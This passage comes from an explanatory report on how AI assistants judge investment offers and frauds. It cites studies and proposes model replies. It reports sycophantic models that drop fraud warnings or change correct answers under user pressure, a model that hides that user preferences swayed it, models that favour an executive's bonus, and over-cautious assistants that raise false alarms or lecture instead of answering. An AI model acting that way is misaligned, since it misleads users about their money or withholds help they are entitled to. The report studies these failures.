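| Risky but legal products | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Frauds | 0% | 13–14% |

Most of the people (77.5 percent) answered at least four of five financial literacy questions correctly. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for the well-informed friend a user might otherwise ask, but not for a professional adviser.

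People also seemed to stop warning users more often than the models did. After the user pushed back, 16 to 26 percent of those who had warned about a fraud said they had stopped, depending on the type of fraud and the user's initial attitude. The models' rates were between 0 and 8 percent. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the participants rated their own answers while GPT-4o rated the models'. When GPT-4o rated the participants' written answers to keen users, only 4 to 12 percent had stopped. Many participants had also lost interest by the second round, in which 29 percent wrote something unusable.

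The figure of zero endorsements also depends on the judge. Powdthavee had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-rate 250 of the models' replies. The two judges always agreed on whether a reply contained a warning, but GPT-4o counted 8 replies as endorsements and Claude counted 50. Only 22 of the 250 replies concerned low-risk funds, so at least 28 of Claude's endorsements were for riskier products or frauds. These counts can't be used to estimate a corrected rate because the sample included later replies and deliberately overrepresented borderline ones. The finding that the models gave strong warnings is more reliable than the finding of zero endorsements. Powdthavee planned to check the judge against 200 human ratings but did not.

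The frauds were also easier to spot than many real ones. One, an AI crypto platform with anonymous operators, promised returns of 15 percent a month with no losing months. Powdthavee acknowledges that real frauds are rarely so clear-cut.

### Why so few endorsements of an index fund?

The models endorsed the low-risk funds much less often than people did, even though they gave almost no warnings about them. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the judge was told not to count a reply as an endorsement if it advised the user to consult a professional or verify the details first. A model that called an index fund an excellent choice but suggested talking to an adviser would therefore score the same as one that offered no opinion.

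One of the three funds was also a questionable test because it was actively managed, charged 0.75 percent a year and allowed withdrawals only once a quarter. Powdthavee counts endorsement as the correct answer, but few active stock funds beat comparable index funds in Morningstar's figures, so not endorsing it was reasonable. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if every endorsement went to the other two funds, the models would have endorsed those only about two-thirds of the time.

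The remaining reluctance looks mostly like a habit of not recommending products, which companies have reasons to encourage. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the asset manager BlackRock, treats investment advice from chatbots as a regulatory problem and tests ways of detecting it. The researchers found advice especially hard to detect when it emerges from the context of a conversation. A company that can't tell where information ends and advice begins may prefer a model that recommends nothing. When the British consumer organization Which? tested free chatbots on money questions in 2026, Microsoft replied that its AI services aren't meant to replace professional advice, and OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT.

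However, assistants don't consistently refer users to professionals. In *Can you trust AI?*, an account of earlier tests by the same organization, Laughlin was surprised at how rarely the tools told people with legal or financial questions to see a registered professional.

There is also a better reason for reluctance, which is that the users in Powdthavee's experiment didn't mention their debts, their emergency savings or when they would need the money. A good adviser would want to know all three before recommending a stock fund. Even so, when someone asks three direct questions about a low-fee index fund, a model should at least say that the fund is a sound product, while leaving open whether it suits that user.

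### False alarms

Index funds are about as easy to recognize as Ponzi schemes, which may be why the models so rarely raised false alarms about index funds. Judging how someone produced a return is harder for the models.

Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, wrote 48 pairs of backtests. Both backtests in a pair used the same strategy, but one contained a single flaw, such as survivorship bias. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to find any flaw unaided. When it read descriptions in plain English, it caught 39 of the 48 flawed backtests but also wrongly flagged 18 of the 48 sound ones. When it read computer code instead, it caught 35 and wrongly flagged 45.

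It caught every case of survivorship bias and every case in which someone had tried many strategies and reported the best, in both formats. It did worst at catching data preparation that lets later information leak into earlier decisions, a flaw with a less familiar name.

With a better prompt, which said what flaws to look for and warned that sound backtests were common, DeepSeek stopped raising false alarms and caught all 48 flawed backtests, in both prose and code. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 of the 48 sound backtests in code as flawed. Asking DeepSeek to act as a "skeptical reviewer" brought back five false alarms and caught no additional flaws, since it was already catching them all.

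A user who pastes in an advertisement won't supply a list of statistical flaws, so the first set of results is probably closer to everyday use. Ulesov and colleagues wrote all the backtests themselves, with only six examples of each flaw, so the false alarm rates for real advertisements could be quite different.

Models also mistake ordinary messages for scams. In the tests for *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini labeled 351 of 1,426 harmless messages as scams, while another commercial model mislabeled only 38.

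### Sycophancy on other financial questions

A model that stands firm about an obvious fraud may still give way on a financial question where the user could plausibly be right. Zhao and colleagues at the AI company Writer asked eight models about company accounts, using questions with one correct answer, and then had the user disagree. The drop in accuracy was mostly modest. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose fraud warnings grew slightly stronger under pressure in Powdthavee's experiment. On one set of questions, its accuracy fell from 87 to 45 percent when the user proposed a different answer, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 87 percent.

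The contrast makes sense if the model can draw on extensive knowledge of frauds but has only its own calculations to rely on when analyzing a company's accounts. A dispute over whether a newsletter beat its benchmark would be more like analyzing the accounts.

Information about the user had a larger effect than disagreement. Zhao and colleagues invented user beliefs and preferences that conflicted with each correct answer and added them to the question. On the same questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 87 to 49 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 24 percent. In about three-quarters of its wrong answers, GPT-5.2 didn't acknowledge that the preferences had affected it. When another model filtered out the preferences first, accuracy rose only to 67 percent for GPT-5.2 and 61 percent for Gemini.

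The researchers made this test hard by writing the preferences to mislead. But assistants that remember earlier conversations can store similar information. A note that the user distrusts index funds might bias the answer to the newsletter message, and the user would have no way of noticing.

A model may also favor whoever it works for. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) instructed eight models to be objective and told them that they reported to a company's chief executive, board or outside auditor. They then asked the models how much to spend on projects such as research. Cutting the spending would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget, and models that reported to the auditor cut 4.3 points more.

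The difference of 3.8 points is small and only weakly significant, and three of the eight models showed no sign of favoring the chief executive. The setting is also very different from consumer advice. The result is still a reason to test an assistant inside the trading app that deploys it, since the app's owner may profit when a user decides to buy.

Irrelevant details can also affect which investment a model chooses. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images made the risky choice 16.8 percentage points more common, but barely changed the models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good. An assistant could therefore give a user the right odds and still make a recommendation that doesn't follow from them.

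Research described by Auburn University (2026) found that models recommended an investment more readily when its description was positive. Newer versions were less susceptible to this but much more loss-averse, which might make them even less likely to recommend a sound stock fund.

### Newer models and everyday money questions

All seven models Powdthavee tested have newer successors, and the version of GPT-4o mini that did so badly dates from July 2024, so some of the weaknesses may be gone. But some newer models still give way to users, at least on questions outside finance. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five newer models on such questions. Under one kind of pressure, Gemini 3 Flash went along with the user in its reasoning 31 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 Mini 79 percent.

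*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes the most recent large test of money questions. Saturn, a British technology firm that serves financial advisers, put 121 questions to 17 current models, five times each. The average pass rate was 43 percent. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 61 percent, and the best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, reached 44 percent.

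These results are less bad than they look, because an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The most common failure was an incomplete answer. Invented rules accounted for 6.1 percent of the failures, or about 3.5 percent of all answers. Another reason for caution is that Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots for clients. The questions covered topics such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how these models would handle a suspicious offer.

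One consumer test comes closer to the app message because it also included a misleading figure that the user hadn't asked anyone to check. In September 2025, Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, a deliberate mistake, since the limit for this British tax-free account is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, as Laughlin reports. But this was only one question, and all of these tools have changed since.

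In 2026, Which? tested five free tools on 15 questions, and their overall scores ranged from 60 to 68 percent. When asked for investment tips, several answers failed to mention the risks of investing or that it is wise to hold stocks for at least five years. Google's AI Overviews linked to a YouTube video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, which is fair.

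### When the user doesn't ask about fraud

Every user in Powdthavee's experiment asked whether the investment was legitimate. Real users often don't ask, and models seem much less reliable at warning them when they don't.

The clearest evidence concerns shopping. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the firm Podqi, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy various brands. Between 4 and 15 percent of the answers, depending on the chatbot, included a risky site, such as one that impersonated a real store. Of those answers, 57 percent recommended the site, 34 percent listed it without comment, and 9 percent warned against it. The comparison with investment fraud is loose, since the chatbots found these sites themselves and a fake store may look normal. But 9 percent is so far below the 100 percent warning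 rate in Powdthavee's follow-up that the direct question about legitimacy probably explains some of the difference.

The security company F-Secure built an open benchmark, ASK, that measures how much caution an assistant volunteers. Its prompts describe situations as an ordinary person would and include questions such as "How do I send this payment?"

Fraud can also be harder to spot when it unfolds gradually. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), models followed scam and legitimate conversations turn by turn and could step in at any point. GPT-4.1 mini stepped in during 120 of 240 scams and 1 of 60 legitimate conversations. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in during 58 of the scams and 19 of the legitimate conversations. Both are small, older models, so current assistants may do better. The models in Powdthavee's study had an easier task because they received a complete description of the offer, with its warning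 signs in one paragraph.

*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was an early benchmark with several rounds. It contains 2,141 fraudulent messages, each in four versions, for a total of 8,564. The later versions add credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal. A model that asks for more details receives the next version. The 15 models had overall success rates ranging from 39 percent for GLM-3 Turbo to 93 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

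The results depended heavily on the model's role. As an assistant giving advice, GPT-4o resisted 97.5 percent of fraudulent services, the category that includes fake investment platforms. When it played the person who had received the message, it resisted 77.2 percent. With fake job advertisements, the same change of role reduced its rate from 76.7 to 1.3 percent. The drop is a reason for care with assistants that can send money on a user's behalf, although pretending to be a victim is an unusual task. The benchmark contains only fraud, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

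### The three example messages

None of these researchers tested any of the three example messages as written.

The WhatsApp message comes closest to the frauds Powdthavee tested. Besides the AI crypto platform, these included a trading site with a live feed of winning trades and a personal "account manager" who urged customers to deposit more, much as the "professor" does. The models warned strongly about such frauds, so a current assistant would probably warn a user who described the whole WhatsApp scheme and asked whether it was legitimate. But Powdthavee's scenarios had no group chat and no deadline. Yang and colleagues tested urgency, and F-Secure tested users who don't suspect anything, but neither test combined all the features of this message. A user who asks only how to buy crypto before midnight, without mentioning the group, may well get instructions and no warning.

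Assistants haven't been tested on the newsletter message. DeepSeek's success with survivorship bias suggests that some models could point out the missing picks if the user asked what was wrong with the advertisement. That success doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted, or notice that $300 is a lot to pay for advice on a $5,000 account.

The app message is also untested, and it is the one most likely to get a bad answer. The user wants a multiplication that any current model can do, so an assistant could do it without questioning the figures. Two of the five tools whose answers Laughlin describes accepted the false figure in the question about the ISA allowance and answered as if it were correct.

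## What should an assistant say?

A good reply to the app message gives the $56,000 figure and adds that it comes from three weeks of results. Replies to the other two messages need different facts, and the reply to the WhatsApp message needs them in a different order, but an assistant can use the same procedure to write all three.

### Six steps

1. Answer the question the user asked.
2. Name the one fact that would most change the judgment.
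3. Show the calculation.
4. Give the base rate for sellers of this kind.
5. Describe what would count as good evidence.
6. Leave the decision with the user.

Nobody has tested these steps together. Experiments support some of them, and the rest are judgments about what a user would find useful.

Whether to answer the question first is one of the judgments an assistant has to make. A user who gets an answer in the first line can see that the assistant isn't dodging the question, and has more reason to read on. But the warning should come first when a literal answer would help someone make an irreversible payment, because some users will act on the first line and stop reading.

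There is better evidence for naming a specific fact. Koehler and Mercer's participants discounted two winning funds once they read that the company ran 30, whereas the standard warning about past performance changed almost nothing. But these experiments don't show that one fact works better than several, and the short lesson that Burke and colleagues tested worked even though it taught five fraud tactics at once. The argument for stopping at one fact is that a user who reads eight concerns can't tell which of them matters. To choose the fact, the assistant can consider how much its verdict would change if each one were different. The reply to the app message would change completely if the crypto strategy had a ten-year record, but hardly at all if its fee were half a percentage point lower.

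If the assistant shows its calculation, users can replace its assumptions with their own. Someone who sees $300 divided by $5,000 can redo the calculation for the $20,000 they expect to have next year, and can catch a mistake. It's unclear whether seeing the calculation makes anyone more likely to accept the conclusion.

Stating a base rate helps, but only partly. In the FTC's weight-loss experiment, nearly half of viewers still expected too much after reading the average result. The assistant should omit the base rate if no comparable group of sellers exists, because a precise figure about the wrong group can mislead a user more than no figure.

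Describing good evidence is another judgment. It gives the user something to request from the seller and makes clear that the assistant doubts this record, not investing in general. It also commits the assistant to a standard before the seller answers. Without one, the assistant could easily give in to an excited user or keep finding new objections to a good record.

The last step is justified by respect for the user's autonomy, so no experiment could settle whether it is right. Saying "The choice is yours" doesn't achieve much after ten sentences of pressure. It is better for the assistant to mention a reason the user might have for going ahead.

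The six steps don't need a paragraph each. For a low-cost index fund, the assistant might only need to say that the fund is sound, what it costs, and that the money should stay invested for at least five years. The assistant should write at the user's level, since a user may accept jargon without understanding it.

### What a fair record contains

An assistant needs a standard to describe good evidence, and US law has a fairly good one. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) introduced the advertising rule that Titan was the first to settle under. An assistant can turn the current text, in the SEC's *Part 275 — Rules and Regulations, Investment Advisers Act of 1940*, into questions for any seller.

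| What an adviser's advertisement must show | What a user can ask |
|---|---|
| Returns after fees, as prominently as returns before fees | What would I have earned after every cost? |
| Results for one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if it is shorter | What happened in the periods you left out? |
| All portfolios run in much the same way, unless leaving some out doesn't materially raise the results | How did the others do? |
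| With results from selected investments, the whole portfolio's results or an offer to supply them promptly | Can I see the complete list? |
| With hypothetical results, the assumptions behind them and the risks of relying on them | Did anyone earn this with real money? |

The rule also requires advisers to be "fair and balanced" when they mention past recommendations. An advertisement that lists five winners and no losers would have trouble meeting that standard. But the rule applies only to advisers who are registered with the SEC or required to be, which excludes most newsletter publishers, though their readers can still ask the questions.

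The exceptions cover some of the claims users are likely to see. Private funds don't have to show the one-, five- and ten-year results. Hypothetical results, including backtests and targets, are exempt from that requirement and the ones about similar portfolios and selected investments. Instead, the adviser needs policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the finances and goals of the people who will see them. According to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Hypothetical ads on the web ensnare another adviser*, the adviser Linden Thomas got into trouble for showing such figures to a mass audience.

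The rule also doesn't require a benchmark or a minimum track record. An adviser with a three-week-old portfolio may advertise three weeks of returns, as long as the presentation is fair. So an advertisement can fully comply with the rule and still be very weak evidence of skill.

Recent guidance from the SEC's staff has loosened the rule somewhat. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026) includes a March 2025 position that lets an adviser show only before-fee results for selected investments, provided that the whole portfolio's results before and after fees appear at least as prominently and cover the same period. The staff takes the same view of measures such as the Sharpe ratio. A fee of 2 percent a year would lower a fund's Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to about 0.38 if its volatility were 16 percent, so a user comparing two funds should ask whether both ratios are after fees.

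In January 2026 the staff added that an adviser may sometimes advertise returns with only the fees that past clients paid deducted, even if new clients will pay more. Whether this is misleading depends on the whole advertisement. If past clients paid 0.5 percent a year and the user would pay 1.5 percent, the advertised returns are about one percentage point a year higher than what the user would have earned. The guidance has no legal force, but it indicates when the staff would recommend enforcement.

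In October 2026 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that lets brokers show projected or targeted returns, which they previously could do only in a few situations. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that brokers must explain their assumptions and the risks of relying on the projection. State regulators had wanted the rule to ensure that retail investors have the expertise and resources to understand the projections they receive. FINRA says the new rule isn't meant for broad retail advertising. A model trained before the change might wrongly tell a user that a broker's projection is illegal, so an assistant should look up the current rule before calling a projection illegal.

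Testimonials need similar care. An adviser who uses one must disclose whether the person giving it is a client, whether the adviser paid for it, and any material conflicts of interest. This disclosure mainly helps a user learn who paid. The SEC's examiners devoted a December 2025 risk alert to testimonials, endorsements and third-party ratings, according to Vedder's *SEC Staff's Latest Marketing Rule Risk Alert Highlights Observations Regarding Testimonials*.

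### Checking who is selling

An assistant should also help users check who they are dealing with, because a record that looks fair is useless if the seller invented it. In the United States, FINRA runs BrokerCheck for brokers, and the SEC has a separate search for investment advisers. In Britain, the FCA runs Firm Checker and the fuller Financial Services Register. In Australia, the financial regulator, ASIC, runs the Professional Registers Search.

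Once consumers find a firm on the register, the FCA tells them to check that it has permission for the particular service and that its contact details match the ones they were given. If the register has no contact details, or the firm says they are out of date, the consumer should phone the FCA. Checking contact details is meant to catch clone firms, which are fraudsters using the name of a real company. A user who finds the real company on the register but phones the number in the fraudster's email will still reach the fraudster.

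The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) distinguishes authorised firms, which have permission to provide certain products and services, from registered firms, which meet certain requirements but don't have that permission. A seller who says "we're registered with the FCA" may be telling the truth but not have permission to sell the investment.

Fraudsters can fake the check itself. The FCA warns of fake register addresses that differ slightly in spelling from the real one, so the user should type the address instead of following a link. Scammers can also make the FCA's phone numbers appear on a caller's display. The FCA doesn't use WhatsApp, so any message sent there in its name is fake.

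Correctly confirming that a firm is authorised doesn't rule out fraud or a poor investment. In Financial Reporter's *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud*, critics point out that fraudsters may use a registered firm as a decoy and then redirect the victim to a different one. The FCA claims only that using an authorised firm with the right permissions greatly reduces the risk of harm. An honest, authorised firm can still sell an expensive fund that trails its benchmark.

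A name's presence on a regulator's warning list is a strong reason not to pay, but its absence means little. ASIC's list has more than 4,000 entries, according to *An AI investment scam journey* on Moneysmart, the regulator's consumer website. ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year. The two figures count different things, but many scams probably never reach the list.

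Moneysmart also warns that scammers plant false reviews and articles to get them into search results and AI-generated answers. An assistant that searches the web for a company's name may therefore find praise that the company's operators wrote, so it shouldn't count favorable reviews as evidence that the company is genuine. It should check the register directly or, if it can't, say so and explain how the user can.

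### A reply about the newsletter

The user has $5,000 and has asked whether a $300 subscription is worth it. An assistant could reply:

> The newsletter probably isn't worth paying for with $5,000. The $300 fee would take 6 percent of your account every year, so the picks would have to beat a cheap index fund by about six percentage points just to break even. If they beat it by three points, which would be excellent, you'd earn an extra $150 and pay $300 for it. The five winners are weak evidence because the ad leaves out the other picks, and a newsletter that recommends dozens of stocks a year will nearly always have a few big winners. In the best studies, which are old, the average stock-picking newsletter roughly matched similar stocks before its fee. If you'd like to judge the picks yourself, you could ask the publisher for a complete list with dates and prices, and I can compare it with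 an index fund if you paste it here. Ten good years on a complete list could make the newsletter worth paying for with a much larger account, though probably not with yours. Enjoying reading it would also be a good reason to subscribe.

The fee comes before the missing picks because, at this account size, the fee alone is almost enough to reach a judgment. On a much larger account, the complete list of picks could change the judgment most. The last sentence is there because the user may want something other than a higher return.

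Recommending that the user ask for the full list is a judgment, but it follows closely from the evidence on selection. A list kept by an outsider is better, since the publisher might leave out some losers. If the publisher refuses, the user is left with the base rate. The refusal doesn't prove anything worse, because the publisher may just not want to give its archive away.

A flattering assistant would write, "Those are incredible picks! Just one winner like that could pay for the subscription several times over." The claim about the subscription could well be true, since $500 invested in a stock that quadrupled would gain $1,500. But the assistant has repeated the advertiser's selection and made it more persuasive by adding a calculation.

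A preachy assistant would write, "Past performance does not guarantee future results. All investments carry risk, and you should consult a licensed financial adviser before making any decision." An adviser could easily cost as much as the $300 purchase the user asked about, and the warning is generic enough to apply to an index fund too.

### A reply about the app

The app user wants to know what $2,000 would be worth in a year at the advertised 2,700 percent:

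> A 2,700 percent return would turn $2,000 into $56,000, but I wouldn't count on anything like that. The strategy is three weeks old, so nobody has earned that much. The ad takes a gain of about 21 percent in three weeks, which would turn $2,000 into about $2,420, and assumes the same gain about 17 times in a row. A crypto strategy with no skill behind it could gain 21 percent by luck in perhaps one three-week period out of seven. If that's what happened here, there's roughly a two-in-three chance that you'd have between $650 and $3,200 after a year. I'd ask whether the 21 percent came from real customer accounts, after fees, and compare it with holding the main cryptocurrencies for the same three weeks, though even good answers couldn't show much yet. If you still want to try it, I'd look the company up on the official register first, and only use money you could afford to lose.

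The reply includes no base rate because none fits this product. The chance of a lucky gain serves a similar purpose. That chance and the range of outcomes both depend on the assumed volatility, so the reply uses "perhaps" and "roughly". If the user asks, the assistant should state the volatility it assumed and recalculate the figures with a different one.

The assistant mentions the register because the user hasn't said who runs the app. If a stranger had sent the user a link to the app, the assistant would have to warn about fraud first.

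A flattering assistant would reply, "Your $2,000 would be worth $56,000, 28 times your money!" A preachy assistant would refuse to do the multiplication and lecture the user about greed and volatile markets, which is equally unhelpful. The user would learn that the assistant disapproves of crypto, but might never learn that the figure is based on only three weeks of returns.

### A reply about the WhatsApp group

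The third user wants to buy crypto and send it before midnight:

> I urge you not to send anything tonight. This looks very much like an investment fraud, so I won't help with the transfer. They want the money by midnight, and in crypto, which you almost certainly couldn't get back. The profits people post could be fake, and some of those people may be working with the leader. Neither a rising balance nor a successful small withdrawal would prove that the money is there. These schemes often allow small withdrawals to win people's trust. If the offer is honest, you should lose very little by waiting a day. Tomorrow, you could look the company up on your financial regulator's website, call the number listed there rather than one from the group, and ask whether the company runs this group. Have you already sent them any money? If so, I can help you work out what to do next if you tell me how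 you paid.

This reply reverses the usual order and doesn't answer the user's question. A pause would be justified even if the assistant were much less sure of the suspected fraud. If the payment is $1,000 and missing the deadline on an honest offer would cost the user $50, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of fraud is above about 5 percent.

Some people will disagree with an assistant's decision not to help with the transfer. If it declines, it should at least do so openly, and not give vague or wrong instructions in the hope that the user will miss the deadline.

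The reply says "looks very much like" instead of giving a percentage because nobody has measured what share of such groups are fraudulent. The FCA estimates that 1.5 percent of UK adults, or about 800,000 people, experienced an investment or pension fraud in the year to May 2024. That is the share of adults who experienced fraud, not the share of offers that are fraudulent, so using it here would make the group look far safer than it is.

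The final question may be the most useful part. Most victims identified by the FBI's Operation Level Up didn't know they were being deceived, so this user may have already paid and seen no reason to mention it.

A flattering assistant would congratulate the user on finding a supportive community and list the steps for buying crypto, perhaps ending with a reminder to "do your own research". A preachy one might open with several paragraphs on the volatility of crypto and the foolishness of trusting strangers online, which the user would have to read past to find the warning about theft. The user might also feel stupid and go back to the friendlier "professor".

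### The user insists

An assistant should change its verdict when a user brings new evidence, not when the user repeats a claim. If a user says they have done more research, the assistant should ask what they found. The claim alone was enough to make GPT-4o mini drop a fraud warning. "I phoned the company on the number in the official register, and it confirmed that it runs the group" would be important new evidence. "The professor sent me the license" would not, because the license comes from the person under suspicion.

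If the group does belong to an authorised firm, the assistant should plainly withdraw the fraud warning. It can then treat the paid tier like the newsletter and ask for the complete list of past signals.

If the WhatsApp user has no evidence from outside the group, the assistant should keep declining to help with the transfer, but it needn't repeat the whole warning. A sentence or two is enough, along with one practical suggestion, such as phoning the bank before paying.

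The newsletter user can insist without giving a reason. The assistant has already explained the downside, so it should help. It could suggest looking for a refund period and writing down each pick's price on the day it arrives, so that after a year the user has a small record that nobody has cherry-picked.

### The user has already paid

An assistant can suggest that a newsletter subscriber first ask for a refund if the terms allow one. If they don't, the $300 is gone whether or not the subscriber follows the picks, so it is no longer a reason not to follow them. The remaining question is whether the picks are better than an index fund from now on. The base rate gives no reason to expect that, and a handful of stocks is much riskier than a fund that holds hundreds.

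If a user has already paid the WhatsApp group, speed matters more than explanation. The assistant should tell them to send nothing more, even if the group demands a tax or fee to release the money. They should immediately ask their bank, card company or crypto exchange whether it can stop or recall the payment. They should also save the messages, wallet addresses and transaction numbers before leaving the group, since the operators may delete the chat.

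Then they should report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in the United States, Report Fraud in Britain, or Scamwatch in Australia. Moneysmart says Scamwatch also passes reports to other agencies.

A scam victim's chance of getting money back depends on the country and how they paid. In Britain, payments made to scammers since October 7, 2024 may qualify for reimbursement, according to an FCA warning reported in Traders Union's *FCA warns UK consumers over Claims Check Live clone firm*. Users are much more likely to recover a transfer between British bank accounts than crypto sent from their own wallet. An assistant should mention that reimbursement is possible without promising it. It should also warn that anyone who offers to recover the money for a fee is probably running another scam.

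### The user wants a small gamble

Suppose the app user replies that they understand all this and want to put in $200 for fun. The assistant should help. If it hasn't already given the odds of doubling the money and of losing more than half, it can give them once, then move on to practical matters.

Fixed costs matter most because they take a larger share of a small account. If the app charged $5 a month, the user would pay $60 a year, or 30 percent of a $200 account. The assistant could also suggest deciding now whether to add money after a good month, since it is harder to decide calmly when the balance has just jumped.

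The same request about the WhatsApp group needs a different answer. If the operators decide the result, a $100 "test" isn't a gamble, and they may let the user win. The assistant should say that a successful test would prove nothing, and still advise against paying.

### The record turns out to be good

Suppose the newsletter's publisher supplies every pick from the last ten years. An outside tracker kept the list, and the picks beat a benchmark of similar stocks by 4 percentage points a year before the subscription fee. The assistant should say clearly that this is a good record and raise its estimate of the newsletter's skill, but not all the way to 4 points.

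By Metrick's figure, the standard error of a typical ten-year record is about 3 points a year, so luck could easily account for much of the gap. A simple way to allow for this starts from the average newsletter, whose picks roughly match their benchmark, and moves partway toward the new record:

expected advantage = observed advantage × s² / (s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error, and s measures how much newsletters differ in true skill. If we assume s is 2 percentage points, the expected advantage is 4 × 4/13, or about 1.2 points a year.

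On $5,000 that is worth about $62 a year, far less than the $300 fee. On $100,000 it is worth about $1,230. The subscription breaks even at around $24,000, or at $15,000 if newsletters differ more in skill and s is 3 points. The assistant can therefore tell this user that the newsletter may well be good, but that $5,000 is too little to recover the fee. It should tell a friend with $100,000 who asked about the same list that the subscription is probably worth buying, as long as they can tolerate the extra risk of owning individual stocks.

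## How could one measure whether an assistant's skepticism is well calibrated?

An assistant's skepticism is well calibrated if the strength of its doubt matches the actual chance that a claim is misleading or fraudulent. One good reply about a newsletter doesn't show that the assistant can reliably tell good offers from bad ones, so researchers have to show it many of both and compare its doubts with the facts.

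A measure that counts only the frauds an assistant catches would reward one that warned about everything. Overall accuracy can also hide false alarms. In the tests for *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, Gemini classified 87 percent of messages correctly despite raising many false alarms.

People can also be wary of fraud in general but still trust a particular fraudulent offer. According to the FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Fraud?* (2026), heavy media coverage can lead consumers to overestimate how common fraud is. Yet most of the people surveyed missed the warning signs in an offer of a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 percent a year.

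### Discrimination and readiness to warn

Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. It needs only the share of bad offers that the assistant warns against, H, and the share of sound offers that it wrongly warns against, F (the false-alarm rate). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is again the point on the bell curve with a share p of all draws below it.

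Signal detection theory assumes that each offer arouses some suspicion in the assistant, and that bad offers arouse more on average. The levels of suspicion for bad and sound offers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, and is zero for an assistant that can't tell the offers apart. The assistant warns whenever its suspicion passes a cutoff, and c is the position of that cutoff. A negative c means the assistant is quick to warn.

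| | Cautious assistant | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bad offers it warns against (H) | 98% | 90% |
| Sound offers it warns against (F) | 60% | 10% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Readiness to warn (c) | −1.2 | 0 |

The cautious assistant catches more frauds but is worse at telling bad offers from sound ones. If the selective assistant lowered its cutoff until it also caught 98 percent of the bad offers, it would wrongly warn against about 31 percent of the sound ones, roughly half as many as the cautious assistant does.

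The formula fails if an assistant never raises a false alarm, because z(0) is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to each count of warnings and one to each total. If the assistant grades its warnings, say from 0 to 10, they can instead calculate the chance that a random bad offer gets a stronger warning than a random sound one. This chance, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and calculating it doesn't require assuming the bell curves.

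### Did the games teach judgment or suspicion?

Researchers have used these measures to test whether training helps people judge news or only makes them distrust it. In the online game Bad News, the player runs a fake news operation and learns six manipulation techniques by using them. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterward. This could mean that they had become better judges or that they trusted every headline less.

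*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five papers on the game Bad News and a similar one. In one group of 96 players, the AUC, a measure of how well they told true news from false, rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance. Their bias score, which runs from −1 for calling everything true to 1 for calling everything false, rose from 0.07 to 0.24, so they had mostly become more suspicious.

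Discrimination improved in the largest study, of 13,564 players, where the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But that study's researchers had invented the false headlines and taken the true ones from major news events, so many players would already have known which were true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games did not improve discrimination when the true and false items were comparable.

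However, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos both helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no change in either. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had reported a clear improvement, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterward, and the second set may have been easier. The newer experiment gave half of its 150 Indian participants the sets in the opposite order, and the improvement disappeared. It was too small to rule out a slight benefit, so it doesn't contradict the pooled result outright. Some researchers on each side are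 also defending their own earlier work.

Whether extra suspicion does harm depends on which mistake people already tend to make. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled judgments from 194,438 people and found that they were better at recognizing false news than at accepting true news. More suspicion would make them doubt true news even more. Investment offers may be different, since participants who received no instruction in the trial by Burke and colleagues slightly preferred the frauds to the legitimate offer.

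That trial compared average ratings, and Higham warns that this method can make a change in bias look like better discrimination. But a general rise in suspicion would ordinarily lower both ratings without changing their order. The fraud lessons reversed the order, so bias alone probably can't explain the result.

### Five models and 300 conversations about housing

*Beyond Detection*, from August 2026, applies a similar distinction to language models. The researchers wrote 300 conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. They started with 20 rental settings and wrote one legitimate version and four fraudulent or unsafe versions of each. In the fraudulent or unsafe versions, the contact was an impostor, the contact was real but had no control over the property, the evidence was too weak to justify the next step, or the payment link was unauthorized. Each version came in alarming,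 neutral and reassuring wordings.

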